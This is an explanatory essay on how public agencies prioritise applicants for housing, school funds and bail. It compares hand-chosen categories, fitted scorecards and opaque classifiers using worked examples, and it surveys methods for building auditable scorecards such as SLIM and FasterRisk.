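# Scorecards, Priority Categories and Opaque Classifiers in Public Agencies: The Case for Simple Models That Can Be Audited

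## How agencies decide who comes first

A public agency that cannot help everyone who qualifies, or check everyone it might want to check, must decide who comes first. Some agencies leave the choice to caseworkers, while others use a queue or a lottery, give priority to groups such as veterans, or compute a score for each person. A growing number get the score from a predictive model, software that uses past records to estimate how likely someone is to leave school early, stay unemployed or lose a home. Researchers and officials disagree about whether predictive models are worth using, largely because they disagree about whether anyone outside the agency can check the results.

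The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Rationing Services*, starts from the premise that demand for a free public good has no theoretical limit, so the agency providing it must ration it somehow, if only by making people wait, travel and fill in forms. For American housing aid, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rental Assistance and Affordability* (2026) compares 4.8 million assisted households with 19.14 million renters with very low incomes in 2023, a ratio of about one to four. The ratio is rough because some programmes admit people with higher incomes and some poor renters are ineligible for other reasons. According to Family Promise (2026), a charity for homeless families, the average wait for a housing voucher was 23 months in 2009 and up to 27 months in 2025, and some areas have closed their waiting lists.

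Agencies also have to choose whom to investigate, since a tax authority can audit only some returns and a benefits office can look into only some claimants. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists public uses of prediction for offering help, such as support for jobseekers and early warnings in schools, and for finding people to investigate, such as tax audits and fraud detection. An agency can use the same method for both, ranking everyone and acting on as many people from the top as its staff and money allow. The family at the top gets a flat or an investigation, depending on whether the list is for housing or fraud.

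### The methods in use

Caseworker judgement is the least formal method. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who apply policy to individuals and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. They are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances, but with huge caseloads they end up processing people in bulk. At worst, Lipsky argues, they resort to favouritism and stereotyping.

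First come, first served removes much of that discretion and looks fair. But it favours people who have time to wait, and as Lipsky points out, a plain queue has no way to identify someone in extraordinary need. Staff can also still do favours by calling people on a waiting list out of turn, as they did in Boston's public housing.

A lottery can give every applicant the same odds or deliberately favour some. Johnson and Zhang (2025) mention in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* that some places in the US gave residents of vulnerable neighbourhoods better odds of receiving rent relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. HUD, the US housing department, tells local authorities that a lottery suits them better than ordering applicants by application date if demand typically exceeds what they can offer.

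Under categorical prioritisation, officials choose by hand which groups to serve first, such as veterans or households below an income limit. Johnson and Zhang's *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) treats this as the method that predictive models would replace in much of American social policy.

A scorecard is a short list of characteristics, each worth a fixed number of points, and the sum sets a person's priority. In a hand-made scorecard, people decide the points. New Zealand ranks applicants for social housing in roughly this way. Assessors rate the adequacy, suitability, affordability, sustainability and accessibility of the applicant's current home, and the five ratings produce one score, as NZCCSS's *Housing Insecurity in Aotearoa's Older People* (2024) describes. The score is a letter and a number, with A20 the most urgent, according to Community Law's *Qualifying for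 social housing*. Real systems mix methods, though. New Zealand adds a category rule to its scorecard, putting households with a child at risk of rheumatic fever on a fast track ahead of people with higher ratings, as the Ministry of Social Development explains in *Official Information Act Request* (2025).

A fitted scorecard can look identical on paper, but its points come from a statistical analysis of past data on a chosen outcome.

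The last method is the opaque classifier, a predictive model whose path from inputs to output a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Switching to a predictive system can greatly change who qualifies for help. Le and Espinoza (2024) report in *Building Fairer Futures* that the number of Nevada pupils who qualified for extra school funding fell from 288,000 to 63,000 when the state replaced an income-based formula with a commercial system that predicted which pupils would fail to graduate.

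### Eight households and three flats

In an invented example, a city housing office has three flats and eight applicants, and is considering three allocation rules.

The category rule puts veterans first, then households with incomes under $20,000, then everyone else, and breaks ties by date of application. The scorecard has five lines:

- homeless in the past year, whether in a shelter, a car or outdoors: 3 points
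- eviction notice: 2 points
- income under $20,000: 2 points
- child under five: 1 point
- member with a disability: 1 point

The model is an opaque classifier. It takes in sixty fields from city and hospital records and returns the probability that a household will enter a shelter within twelve months.

The last column of the table shows which households would have entered a shelter within the year if none of the eight had received a flat. No real office could know this when it makes the decision.

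| Household, in order of application | Veteran | Scorecard lines that apply | Points | Model's probability | Gets a flat under | Would enter a shelter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbot | yes | none | 0 | 0.08 | category rule | no |
| Blum | no | eviction notice, low income, young child | 5 | 0.38 | category rule, scorecard | yes |
| Cruz | yes | low income, disability | 3 | 0.22 | category rule | no |
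| Dahl | no | homeless, eviction notice, low income | 7 | 0.71 | scorecard, model | yes |
| Evans | no | eviction notice | 2 | 0.64 | model | yes |
| Fofana | no | homeless, low income, young child | 6 | 0.52 | scorecard, model | no |
| Gray | no | disability | 1 | 0.15 | no rule | no |
| Hong | no | eviction notice, low income | 4 | 0.47 | no rule | yes |

Under the category rule, the two veterans get two of the flats, and Blum, the first low-income household to apply, gets the third. Under the scorecard, Dahl and Fofana replace the veterans, because military service earns no points. Under the model, Blum loses out to Evans, who has only 2 points on the scorecard and an income too high for the second category. Something in the sixty fields raised Evans's score to 0.64, perhaps frequent changes of address or hospital visits, but the clerk who has to tell Blum the result cannot say what it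 was.

Moon and Guha (2026) formally work out a quirk of the category rule in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. The budget runs out partway through one group, which they call the cutoff category. Here it is the four low-income households without a veteran. If the office drew lots among them instead of going by date, each would have a one-in-four chance, which is the number of flats left over divided by the size of the group. A third veteran applying would cut that chance to zero, but the veterans' chances do not depend on how many low-income households apply.

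Moon and Guha compare this with a weighted rule that gives every group a fixed share. If each group received one flat, each veteran would have a one-in-two chance of getting one, and each low-income household a one-in-four chance. Evans and Gray would also each have a one-in-two chance, because they are the only two in the group the office ranked last.

### Scoring the rules

*Capacity* is the share of people the agency can serve or examine, here three in eight. If a shelter stay is the measure of need, four households are in need. A *false positive* is a household that gets a flat without being in need. Abbot and Cruz are false positives under the category rule, and Fofana is one under the other two rules. A *false negative* is a household in need that does not get a flat, as happens to Hong under all three rules.

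*Recall at capacity* is the share of people truly in need whom the agency reaches when it fills its places from the top of the ranking. The category rule reaches one in four, while the scorecard and the model each reach two in four. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) use this fraction to measure the value of a prediction system. They write α for capacity and β for the share of people in need, and note that when α is smaller than β, even perfect prediction reaches only α/β of those in need. In the example, that ceiling is 3/8 divided by 4/8, or three in four.

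*AUC* ("area under the curve") measures the whole ranking, regardless of the number of places. It is the probability that a rule ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is chance. Pairing each of the four households in need with each of the other four gives 16 pairs. The scorecard ranks the household in need higher in 12 of them, for an AUC of 0.75, and the model does so in 14, for 0.875. The model ranks better overall but reaches no more households in need, because it adds Evans and drops Blum. With different invented numbers, the model could also have reached clearly more households in need with the same number of places, but a higher AUC does not guarantee this.

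The category rule gets only 6 pairs right, an AUC of 0.375. That is a poor result if the rule is meant to prevent shelter stays, but officials who put veterans first may do so because they think the city owes them homes. All these figures use the model's *target variable* as the standard. This is the recorded outcome that its developers trained it to predict, and choosing it is a policy decision. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (2023) separates three aims: helping those who are worst off before receiving anything, those who would be best off afterwards, or those who would gain most. These aims can favour different households, since the one worst off today is not always the one a flat would help most.

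A recorded outcome can also miss what it stands for. Suppose Fofana spends the winter in a car with a small child because the shelters feel unsafe. Fofana has no shelter record, so the data show no need. Le and Espinoza warn about this gap when an agency defines homelessness by shelter use. If Fofana is counted as in need, there are five such households, and the scorecard and the model each reach three of them. Selecting Fofana, which had been counted as a false positive, was therefore a good decision.

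How much a false positive matters depends on what the agency does next. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat it as harmless in settings such as unemployment assistance, where selection leads to further screening and support. But if a housing agency wrongly gives Abbot a flat, Hong does not get it. In a fraud check, a false positive means the agency investigates an honest claimant.

### Simple, published, justified

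People who call for transparency tend to conflate three properties. A rule is simple if a person can work through it by hand. It is published if outsiders can read it. It is justified if the agency can give good reasons for its factors, weights and aim.

Simplicity, publication and justification are separate properties of a model. The five-line scorecard is simple, but if the office keeps it secret, applicants can follow it no better than they could a neural network. A vendor could post all the parameters of an enormous model online, which would make it published but not simple. Housing people in alphabetical order is simple and easy to publish, but nobody could justify it. A tax authority might have sound evidence for a complicated audit model that it keeps secret so that evaders cannot work around it. That model could be justified without being simple or published.

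American public housing law already treats publishing selection rules and justifying them as separate duties. Under *Subpart B—Admission* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a housing authority must post its selection policies wherever it takes applications. It must also base any local preferences on local housing needs and priorities, using generally accepted data. Neither duty limits how complicated the rules may become.

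### What an auditor needs

A rule is auditable if an outsider can recompute a decision, see which factors determined it, and test the rule for errors and bias. The federal regulation on public housing waiting lists requires a selection method to leave "a clear audit trail", so that someone can check each selection against the housing authority's plan.

Suppose the office used the scorecard and Hong complains. The auditor needs the version of the rule in force that day, the facts the office recorded about each household and the documents behind them, the number of flats, the tie-breaking rule, and a note of any case in which staff overrode the ranking. With these, the auditor can check the ranking in minutes. Blum has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and Hong has 4. Blum's eviction notice is the obvious thing to check next, because if it was a clerical mistake, Blum drops to 3 and the flat should have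 gone to Hong.

If the office had used the model, the auditor would need the exact version of the software, all sixty inputs for every household, and the owner's permission to run it. The auditor could then reproduce Hong's 0.47 exactly but still not know what produced it. To investigate, the auditor could change one input at a time and see how the output changes, or use a *post-hoc explanation*, a separate, approximate account of why an opaque model gave an output. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, caution that such an account may not reflect how the model actually produced its output. They also warn that when two inputs in a readable formula rise and fall together, the weights no longer reliably show what each one contributes.

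To test even a short formula for errors and bias, an auditor needs evidence that isn't in the formula. The auditor has to find out what later happened to people, including those who got nothing, and compare the results across groups. To judge whether homelessness should count for 3 points and an eviction notice for 2, the auditor also needs to know why someone chose those numbers or, if the scorecard was fitted to data, to have the data and know the outcome it was fitted to predict.

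There are four positions in the debate over which method agencies should use. Some people would keep priority categories that officials choose by hand. Others want simple models, usually short fitted scorecards, that outsiders can check. A third group would use the most accurate model available, even if nobody can understand how it works. A fourth group thinks agencies should stop ranking people by prediction.

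## The case for categories chosen by people

People who want to keep hand-chosen categories are mostly defending how American social programmes already work. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang describe three steps in making a category rule.

Officials decide which attributes should give a person priority. They divide any continuous measure into categories, so that an income of $19,400 becomes "under $20,000". Then they choose the rules that map categories to priority levels, including what happens to someone who belongs to two categories. A predictive model would derive these rules from past data.

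### Vouchers and school budgets

The Housing Choice Voucher programme pays part of a poor household's rent on the private market, and local housing authorities decide who gets the vouchers. Kim (2022), in *Failing the Least Advantaged*, recounts that laws of 1979 and 1983 required authorities to favour applicants who lived in substandard housing, had lost their homes involuntarily or faced severe housing costs. Congress dropped those federal preferences in 1998. It now requires each authority to give three-quarters of its new vouchers to "extremely low-income" households, but an authority may not otherwise use income to order its list. Local officials choose the other attributes that determine priority and decide how to combine them.

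Kim obtained the plans of 59 of Michigan's 63 authorities. The most common preference, in 44% of plans, was for people who live or work in the municipality. Plans also favoured people with jobs (24%), disabled people (22%), homeless people (17%) and veterans (14%). Authorities differed in whether they gave all preferences equal weight and whether they let an applicant add two together.

School finance formulas use the same steps to distribute money. *Using Predicted Academic Performance to Identify At-Risk Students in Public Schools* (Fazlul, Koedel and Parsons, 2023) reports that 44 states gave districts extra funds for low-income pupils in 2021. Of those states, 23 defined low-income pupils as those enrolled for free or reduced-price school meals, which reduces a family's income to a yes or a no.

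California's school funding formula targets pupils enrolled for free or reduced-price meals, pupils learning English and foster children. A district gets an extra 20% of the base amount for each targeted pupil, and a further 65% for each targeted pupil above 55% of enrolment. Suppose the base is $10,000 and a district has 1,000 pupils, 600 of them targeted. The first supplement brings 600 × $2,000, or $1.2 million. The second covers the 50 targeted pupils above 550 and brings 50 × $6,500, or $325,000. A pupil who is both poor and learning English counts once. Bellwether's *Splitting the Bill* (2023) instead recommends full funding for every category a pupil belongs to, because each signals a separate need.

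### Who comes first in the voucher queue

In a national study, *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State*, Zhang and Johnson (2023) used network methods to represent and compare 1,398 local voucher policies, and interviewed officials. They found that many authorities choose not to draw fine distinctions between applicants, a pattern they call "classificatory restraint". Authorities that do set priorities often favour people with formal ties to local institutions.

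Two other surveys suggest how many authorities set no priorities. *Waitlists and Preferences* (McCabe, 2017) found that nearly two-thirds of authorities nationwide reported some preference, so a little over a third reported none. In Michigan, 14 of the 59 authorities in Kim's survey had no preferences and ordered applicants by date or at random.

Avoiding priorities saves agencies work. Officials told McCabe that having to check whether a family is really homeless, or whether someone still has a job, is a substantial obstacle to using them. The preference for locals seems to have more to do with city politics. A director in a Detroit suburb told Kim that the city had objected to applicants from Detroit: "They were taking our vouchers."

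### Why keep them

A category can express an obligation to veterans or to other groups. In Michigan, 29% of the plans favour people who once had assistance and lost it when federal funding lapsed. These applicants may not be the most likely to become homeless, but the authority can reasonably feel that it owes them something. A model trained to predict shelter stays doesn't take that obligation into account.

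Categories also let the public see a value choice and argue about it. If a legislature sets a supplement at 20%, a parent can look up the number, and anyone who thinks it too low knows whom to lobby. The Education Commission of the States' *K-12 Funding Toolkit* (2025) calls for formulas that are "simple, logical, clearly articulated" and informed by families and teachers. But people don't always prefer the more open method. In a 2025 paper by Johnson and Zhang, the American parents surveyed rated predictive algorithms fairer than the traditional methods.

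Category rules also have practical advantages. An agency can write one on the day a new programme opens, before it has the records of past outcomes needed to fit a scorecard or train a model. Anyone with a district's enrolment counts can redo the California calculation above by hand.

The claim that accountable people choose the categories openly fits a state legislature much better than it fits some housing authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Discretionary Authority in the Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2012) notes that authorities must make their plans public, but its researchers had difficulty getting copies in several cases. Many authorities appeared to have bought their plans from private companies, and some thought they could choose only among the options in the purchased text. One director told Kim that her authority's preferences had been in place for decades,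 and she did not know whether staff or city officials had wanted them.

### Rules against predictions in schools

Few studies have tested category rules directly against models. *A Baseline that Matters* does so using student dropout at the Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre in Portugal. It compares the rules with a *Rashomon set*, which is all the models that predict a given dataset almost as well as the best one. This is fairer than comparing them with a single model, because two models with nearly the same accuracy can flag different students and treat groups differently. The study concludes that well-designed category rules are an effective benchmark and may be fairer and simpler to operate than the models.

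That is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from one institution, and a lot depends on what counts as "well-designed". The researchers could judge the rules because they knew who had dropped out. An agency without outcome data can still use a category rule, but it can't tell whether the rule identifies the intended people.

Prediction performed better in a simulation with statewide data from Missouri. Fazlul and colleagues predicted pupils' test scores with a linear formula, which is far simpler than an opaque classifier. The formula used attributes such as poverty, disability, race and changes of school, as well as three-year histories and school averages. They flagged the 26.25% of pupils with the lowest predicted scores and gave them all the money above the base amount. With a budget 25% above that base, each flagged pupil received 1.952 units of funding and every other pupil received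 1. Pupils whose actual scores were in the bottom 26.25% received 1.537 on average, which implies that the formula flagged about 56% of them.

The researchers then compared this with a poverty category of the same size, consisting of pupils the state identifies as poor, mainly through food-benefit records. The prediction sent more money to low scorers, English learners and pupils with disabilities, and less to poor pupils. It was bound to send more to low scorers, since the researchers had built it to find them. A legislature that wanted to compensate for poverty would prefer the category.

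Agencies can also use data to write the categories. Kube (2023) tried this with records of 10,043 households from homelessness services in St. Louis. A model estimated which service was most likely to keep each household from homelessness over two years, and the researchers condensed the estimates into priority rules for groups. Staff would then apply these rules without scoring individual households.

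### Four costs, and the replies

Johnson and Zhang, who did much to describe categorical prioritisation, are also among its sharper critics. Their *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (2019) identifies a "transparency paradox", in which anyone can see which groups come first, but not why. Housing authorities tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend over 30% of their income on rent, although helping the second group arguably fits the purpose of housing aid better. An agency that builds a model at least has to name an outcome, such as homelessness. The meaning of a category can also be unclear. Seattle's homelessness services ranked people by "vulnerability", a term with a "shifting definition" according to PubliCola's *New Standards for Housing Homeless, Aimed at Addressing Racial Bias* (2022).

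Defenders can answer that naming an outcome doesn't explain why it was chosen either, since somebody still has to decide that shelter stays matter more than unaffordable rents. But naming an outcome does give critics a definite aim to test the system against, which many category rules lack. An agency could fix much of this problem by writing down its reason for each category.

Another objection is that well-organised groups win priority. Johnson and Zhang suggest that a model could help people whom officials neglect because of stigma, such as those with substance dependence and a high risk of homelessness. The usual reply is that opponents can see a category and fight it. Tegeler and Reece's history of civil-rights litigation covers voucher rules such as residency preferences. In school finance, EdTrust's *Fund Schools Equitably to Ensure Student Success* (2025) could compare the states'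 published weights with researchers' estimates that pupils in poverty and English learners need two to three times as much funding as others, and it found that only Maryland came close. But suing and lobbying also take organisation, so visibility helps neglected groups mainly when somebody takes up their cause.

When a category depends on a threshold, a small change in income can cause a large change in funding. In the California example, if a family's income rises a dollar above the limit for subsidised meals, its child may no longer be counted, and the district then loses at least $2,000. Changing a category's definition can reclassify far more children. When Fazlul and colleagues replaced free-meal enrolment with the food-benefit measure, 17.8% of Missouri pupils changed status under the category rule. Only 4.4% changed status under the prediction, because its other inputs stayed the same.

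Officials can soften a cliff by adding tiers, although Bellwether warns that they should weigh the benefit against the added complexity. A model doesn't remove the cliff when places are limited. In the invented housing office, Fofana got a flat with a predicted probability of 0.52, while Hong, at 0.47, did not.

The best-documented drawback of priority categories is the work of proving that one belongs to them. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?*, use the term *administrative burden* for the onerous and costly experiences people have when dealing with government programmes. If only a few categories bring priority, officials worry about false claims and ask for more proof. Johnson and Zhang argue that these demands keep out people who belong but lack the time or know-how to show it. They cite the procedures parents must complete before a school district certifies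 a child's disability.

In the voucher programme, applicants who claim a residency preference must prove it when they reach the top of the list, which may be years later. A family that loses its home and moves to the next town while waiting no longer qualifies for the preference. All 59 Michigan authorities also removed applicants who failed to answer a letter within a set time, typically 15 business days, and directors told Kim that many of these people had moved.

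To see whom this hurts most, Kim followed 8,092 national survey respondents whose incomes would have qualified them for a voucher. Those below half the poverty line were 36% more likely to move in a given month than those above one and a half times the line. After Kim controlled for other characteristics, the difference fell to 17% to 19%. The people most in need of a voucher are therefore somewhat more likely to miss the letter.

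Categories are only partly to blame for this. The letters would do the same damage to a waiting list ordered by date, or by a model if applicants had to wait for years. Authorities could send reminders, telephone people or reinstate them more readily, but none of the 59 did. Categories do create the burden of proof, though an agency can sometimes remove it by checking records itself, as with Missouri's food-benefit measure. Johnson and Zhang see the same advantage in models that use administrative records. In both cases, people whom the records miss still have to come forward.

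### What happens when the budget shrinks

A category rule can also widen the gap between groups it never mentions. Moon and Guha analyze this effect for both strict ranking by category and weighted shares, the two rules applied earlier to the invented housing office.

Number the categories from the top, and let nᵢ be the number of people in category i and B the number of places. Under strict ranking, a person in category i has a chance of:

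- 1, if n₁ + … + nᵢ ≤ B
- (B − n₁ − … − nᵢ₋₁) / nᵢ, if the places run out partway through category i
- 0, if the higher categories use up all the places

Under weighted shares, category i has a weight wᵢ, and W is the sum of all the weights. The category receives wᵢB/W places, so each member's chance is wᵢB/(nᵢW), up to a maximum of 1. A group's average chance is the sum of its members' chances across the categories, divided by the size of the group.

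An invented city has 1,000 applicant households, 400 of them with children, and puts families with children first. Of the 500 households headed by women, 300 have children, compared with 100 of the 500 headed by men. The table compares strict ranking with a rule that reserves 60% of places for families with children and 40% for everyone else.

| Places | Strict ranking: women housed | Strict ranking: men housed | Ratio | Weighted shares: women housed | Weighted shares: men housed | Ratio |
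| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 73% | 47% | 1.6 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 500 | 67% | 33% | 2.0 | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 400 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 47% | 33% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 23% | 17% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.4 |

With 500 places, strict ranking houses all 400 families with children and leaves 100 places for the other 600 households, giving each a one-in-six chance. About 333 households headed by women and 167 headed by men get places, a ratio of two to one.

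As places fall from 600 to 400, the gap under strict ranking grows from 27 percentage points to 40. Below 400 it shrinks, to 5 points when there are 50 places. Households headed by women would still be three times as likely to get a home then, but an official who watched only the gap might think the problem had almost gone away. Moon and Guha argue that the ratio may be closer to what applicants experience.

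One example uses October 2024 data from shelters in a large North American city. If families were ranked first and there was housing for only 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get a place. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, which makes refugees about 26% more likely to be housed. Using weighted shares of 70% for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that 26% to 13%.

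Moon and Guha warn that under strict ranking the ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources run short. In the invented city it stops at 3, because the top category includes 60% of the households headed by women and 20% of those headed by men. It could grow without limit only if almost nobody in one group were in the top category. Officials can therefore check for the problem in advance by counting how many households from each group are in that category.

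Weighted shares also have drawbacks. With 400 places, strict ranking houses every family with children, while weighted shares leave 160 of those families waiting so that 160 other households can have homes. In Moon and Guha's simple version, places go unused once a category has more than it needs, though a real agency would probably reassign them.

The same arithmetic applies if a model replaces the categories. Moon and Guha treat a ranking of individuals as a strict ranking of categories with one person in each, so the outcome depends on which groups the model ranks near the top. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* puts the odds in New York City's recent lotteries for privately owned affordable homes at one in 592. At those odds, a strict ranking would house only the first one or two people in every thousand.

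## The case for simple models that can be audited

Supporters of simple models want agencies to use past records to decide who comes first. They argue that a fitted scorecard with roughly five lines often predicts about as well as an opaque classifier, and that people can find the scorecard's mistakes much more easily.

### Why crude formulas predict well

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used a scorecard to rate prisoners in Illinois from 0 to 21 and predict whether they would succeed on parole. Some of the points were for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Anyone who read the scorecard could see what to object to, although being readable did not make it fair.

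In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional judges each case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) reports that large reviews since then have consistently favoured the formulas, even over the most experienced professionals.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, went further in 1979. Statisticians normally use data to estimate how much weight to give each factor. Dawes found that adding up the factors with equal weights also predicts well, as long as someone has chosen sensible factors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

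Simple models work partly because the exact weights change the ranking less than one might expect. People with rent arrears are more likely to have an eviction notice, so a formula that stresses either problem puts many of the same people near the top. Suppose two factors on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. The weighted sum and the plain sum have a correlation of 0.98, and it would still be 0.95 if the two factors were uncorrelated.

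Estimated weights also contain errors, especially when an agency has few past cases. Equal weights need no estimating, so in a small sample they can predict better than weights fitted to the data. They predict poorly if someone gets the direction of a factor wrong, or if a factor matters only in combination with another. Dawes's finding also supports the use of hand-made scorecards.

### Select, regress and round

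Jung and colleagues turned these ideas into a recipe that an analyst can follow with free software. The analyst first converts the records into yes-or-no lines, for example by dividing age into bands, and then takes three steps:

- Select: starting with an empty scorecard, add whichever characteristic most improves the fit to past data, and repeat until the scorecard has the desired number.
- Regress: fit a logistic regression to the selected lines. This gives each line a coefficient, which measures how much it raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome. The researchers use a version called the lasso, which shrinks weak coefficients towards zero.
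- Round: choose a maximum number of points, M, and set each line's points to M × coefficient ÷ largest coefficient (ignoring its sign), rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose the regression gives an eviction notice a coefficient of 0.9, a steady job −0.3 and a young child 0.5. With M = 3, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by 3/0.9 to get 3, −1 and 1.67, then rounds these to 3, −1 and 2 points.

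Rounding loses some information. Before rounding, a household with an eviction notice and a steady job scores 0.6, slightly ahead of a household whose only scored factor is a young child, at 0.5. After rounding, both have 2 points, and the office needs a tie-breaker. With M = 1, the points would be 1, 0 and 1, and a steady job would no longer affect the score.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets that researchers often use to compare algorithms. The tasks included assessing credit risk, diagnosing heart disease and recognising poisonous mushrooms. The simple rules used at most ten characteristics and at most 3 points per line. Jung and colleagues compared the rules with two kinds of logistic regression and a random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. These models could use every characteristic in a dataset, 20 on average.

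Rules with five characteristics had an average AUC of 0.87 on cases not used to fit them, about as good as the full regressions. Rounding reduced performance by less than one percentage point. The random forest was meaningfully better, with an AUC of 0.92. It ranked about 8% of pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order, compared with 13% for the simple rules. On one set of chess endgames, all the methods that add up separate factors did poorly.

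The figure of "five characteristics" also slightly understates the complexity of the simple rules, because a characteristic with several possible values counted as one even if it took up several lines. None of the tasks involved ranking people for a public service, so agencies would still have to measure the loss on their own data.

The paper also explains mathematically why simplification costs so little compared with a full regression. Jung and colleagues treat the simple score as the full regression's score plus random noise. Let A be the full regression's AUC, and let γ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. If both follow normal distributions, then

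simple rule's AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across the 21 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. The formula leaves out whatever a random forest gains by finding patterns that the regression misses.

### A bail rule with two questions

The same researchers studied 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from the prosecutor's office of a large American city. Judges there had to decide whether to release defendants before trial or set bail, and the only legally relevant risk was that a defendant would miss a court date.

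The first scorecard used five characteristics. It gave 3 points for unstable housing and added or subtracted points for the type of defence lawyer. Both helped to predict missed court dates, but they could also have kept poorer defendants in jail. After discussions with experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and previous missed court dates. Supporters of simple models hope for this kind of correction, in which people can see a questionable line and remove it before any judge uses the scorecard. Some critics reply that leaving out information can itself harm disadvantaged groups.

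| Age | Points | Previous missed court dates | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 20 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | one | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

If judges released everyone with 3 points or fewer, a 40-year-old who had missed one court date would go home, but a 25-year-old with the same record would have 4 points and face bail.

Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 79% of defendants, compared with 69% under the judges, and that the share missing a court date would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The two-question rule did almost as well as models that used all 64 recorded characteristics.

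These are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a defendant would have come to court under a decision the judge did not make. Judges may also have noticed something about a defendant that is not in the records. To test how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled the odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. It typically changed the estimated rate of missed court dates by about half a percentage point, so the result looks fairly robust. However, a judge could read every line of the scorecard without learning that it was fitted using only defendants whom judges had released.

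### Searching for the best scorecard

With select, regress and round, the analyst finds a good formula with decimals and hopes that the rounded version is also good. Other researchers have the computer search for whole-number scorecards directly, which is hard because there are so many of them. If the invented housing office turned its sixty fields into sixty yes-or-no lines and used five of them, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5 except zero, there would be about 546 billion possible scorecards.

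Berk Ustun and Rudin developed a method called SLIM, short for "supersparse linear integer model". As *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) sets out, it looks for the scorecard that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ₀ × number of lines + λ₁ × sum of the points, ignoring signs.

The points must be whole numbers within fixed limits, and the analyst chooses λ₀ and λ₁. If λ₀ is 0.01 and λ₁ is negligible, an extra line is worth including only if it reduces the share of misclassified cases by at least one percentage point.

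SLIM is designed for yes-or-no decisions, so its scores may not rank people well. That is a drawback for an agency that fills its places from the top of a list. Ustun and Rudin (2016) addressed this in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* with RiskSLIM, which minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × number of lines.

Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is person i's total score, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the person had the outcome and −1 otherwise. The first term penalises confident mistakes. A score of 2, for example, corresponds to a predicted risk of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, and adds 0.13 to the sum if the outcome happened and 2.13 if it did not. C₀ sets the penalty for each extra line.

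An agency using RiskSLIM can limit the number of lines in a scorecard, forbid two related facts from appearing together, or limit the difference between two groups' selection rates. RiskSLIM can also prove that no scorecard meeting these restrictions achieves a better value of the objective on the past data than the one it found. If that scorecard still predicts badly, searching longer won't help, and the agency needs to relax its restrictions or find better data.

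Proving that a scorecard is the best possible can take a long time. In a test with 50,000 artificial records and 20 characteristics, RiskSLIM found a good scorecard in 9 minutes but needed 234 minutes to find the best one. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives up the guarantee of finding the best scorecard in order to run faster. It minimises the same penalty for mistakes as RiskSLIM, with at most k lines in the scorecard and whole-number points from −5 to 5. It chooses a multiplier m and calculates the risk as 1/(1 + exp(−s/m)), where s is the total score, so one point can stand for a larger or smaller change in risk.

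FasterRisk starts with decimal coefficients and adds one line at a time, keeping the ten best partial formulas at each stage. It then swaps individual lines to create other formulas that fit almost as well. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers for each formula and rounds the coefficients one by one, each time choosing the rounding that should harm the fit least. The user gets a collection of scorecards within minutes. On one set of criminal-justice records, RiskSLIM could not finish any scorecard with more than two lines within 15 minutes. FasterRisk also had the highest AUC in tests on six datasets.

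Researchers disagree about whether agencies need optimization methods such as SLIM to build scorecards. Rudin writes that rounding a regression's coefficients tends to produce inaccurate scorecards. But when Jung and colleagues compared their own rounding method with SLIM on 21 datasets, both classified 86% of cases correctly on average, even though they gave SLIM up to six hours per model.

The rounding method matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lasso regression with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the most important line of the scorecard counts no more than the third. Scaling them to a maximum of 3 before rounding, as Jung and colleagues do, gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. This simple recipe is probably a sensible starting point for many agencies. The optimisers are more useful when the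 scorecard has to meet legal or practical restrictions.

### The trouble with explaining an opaque model

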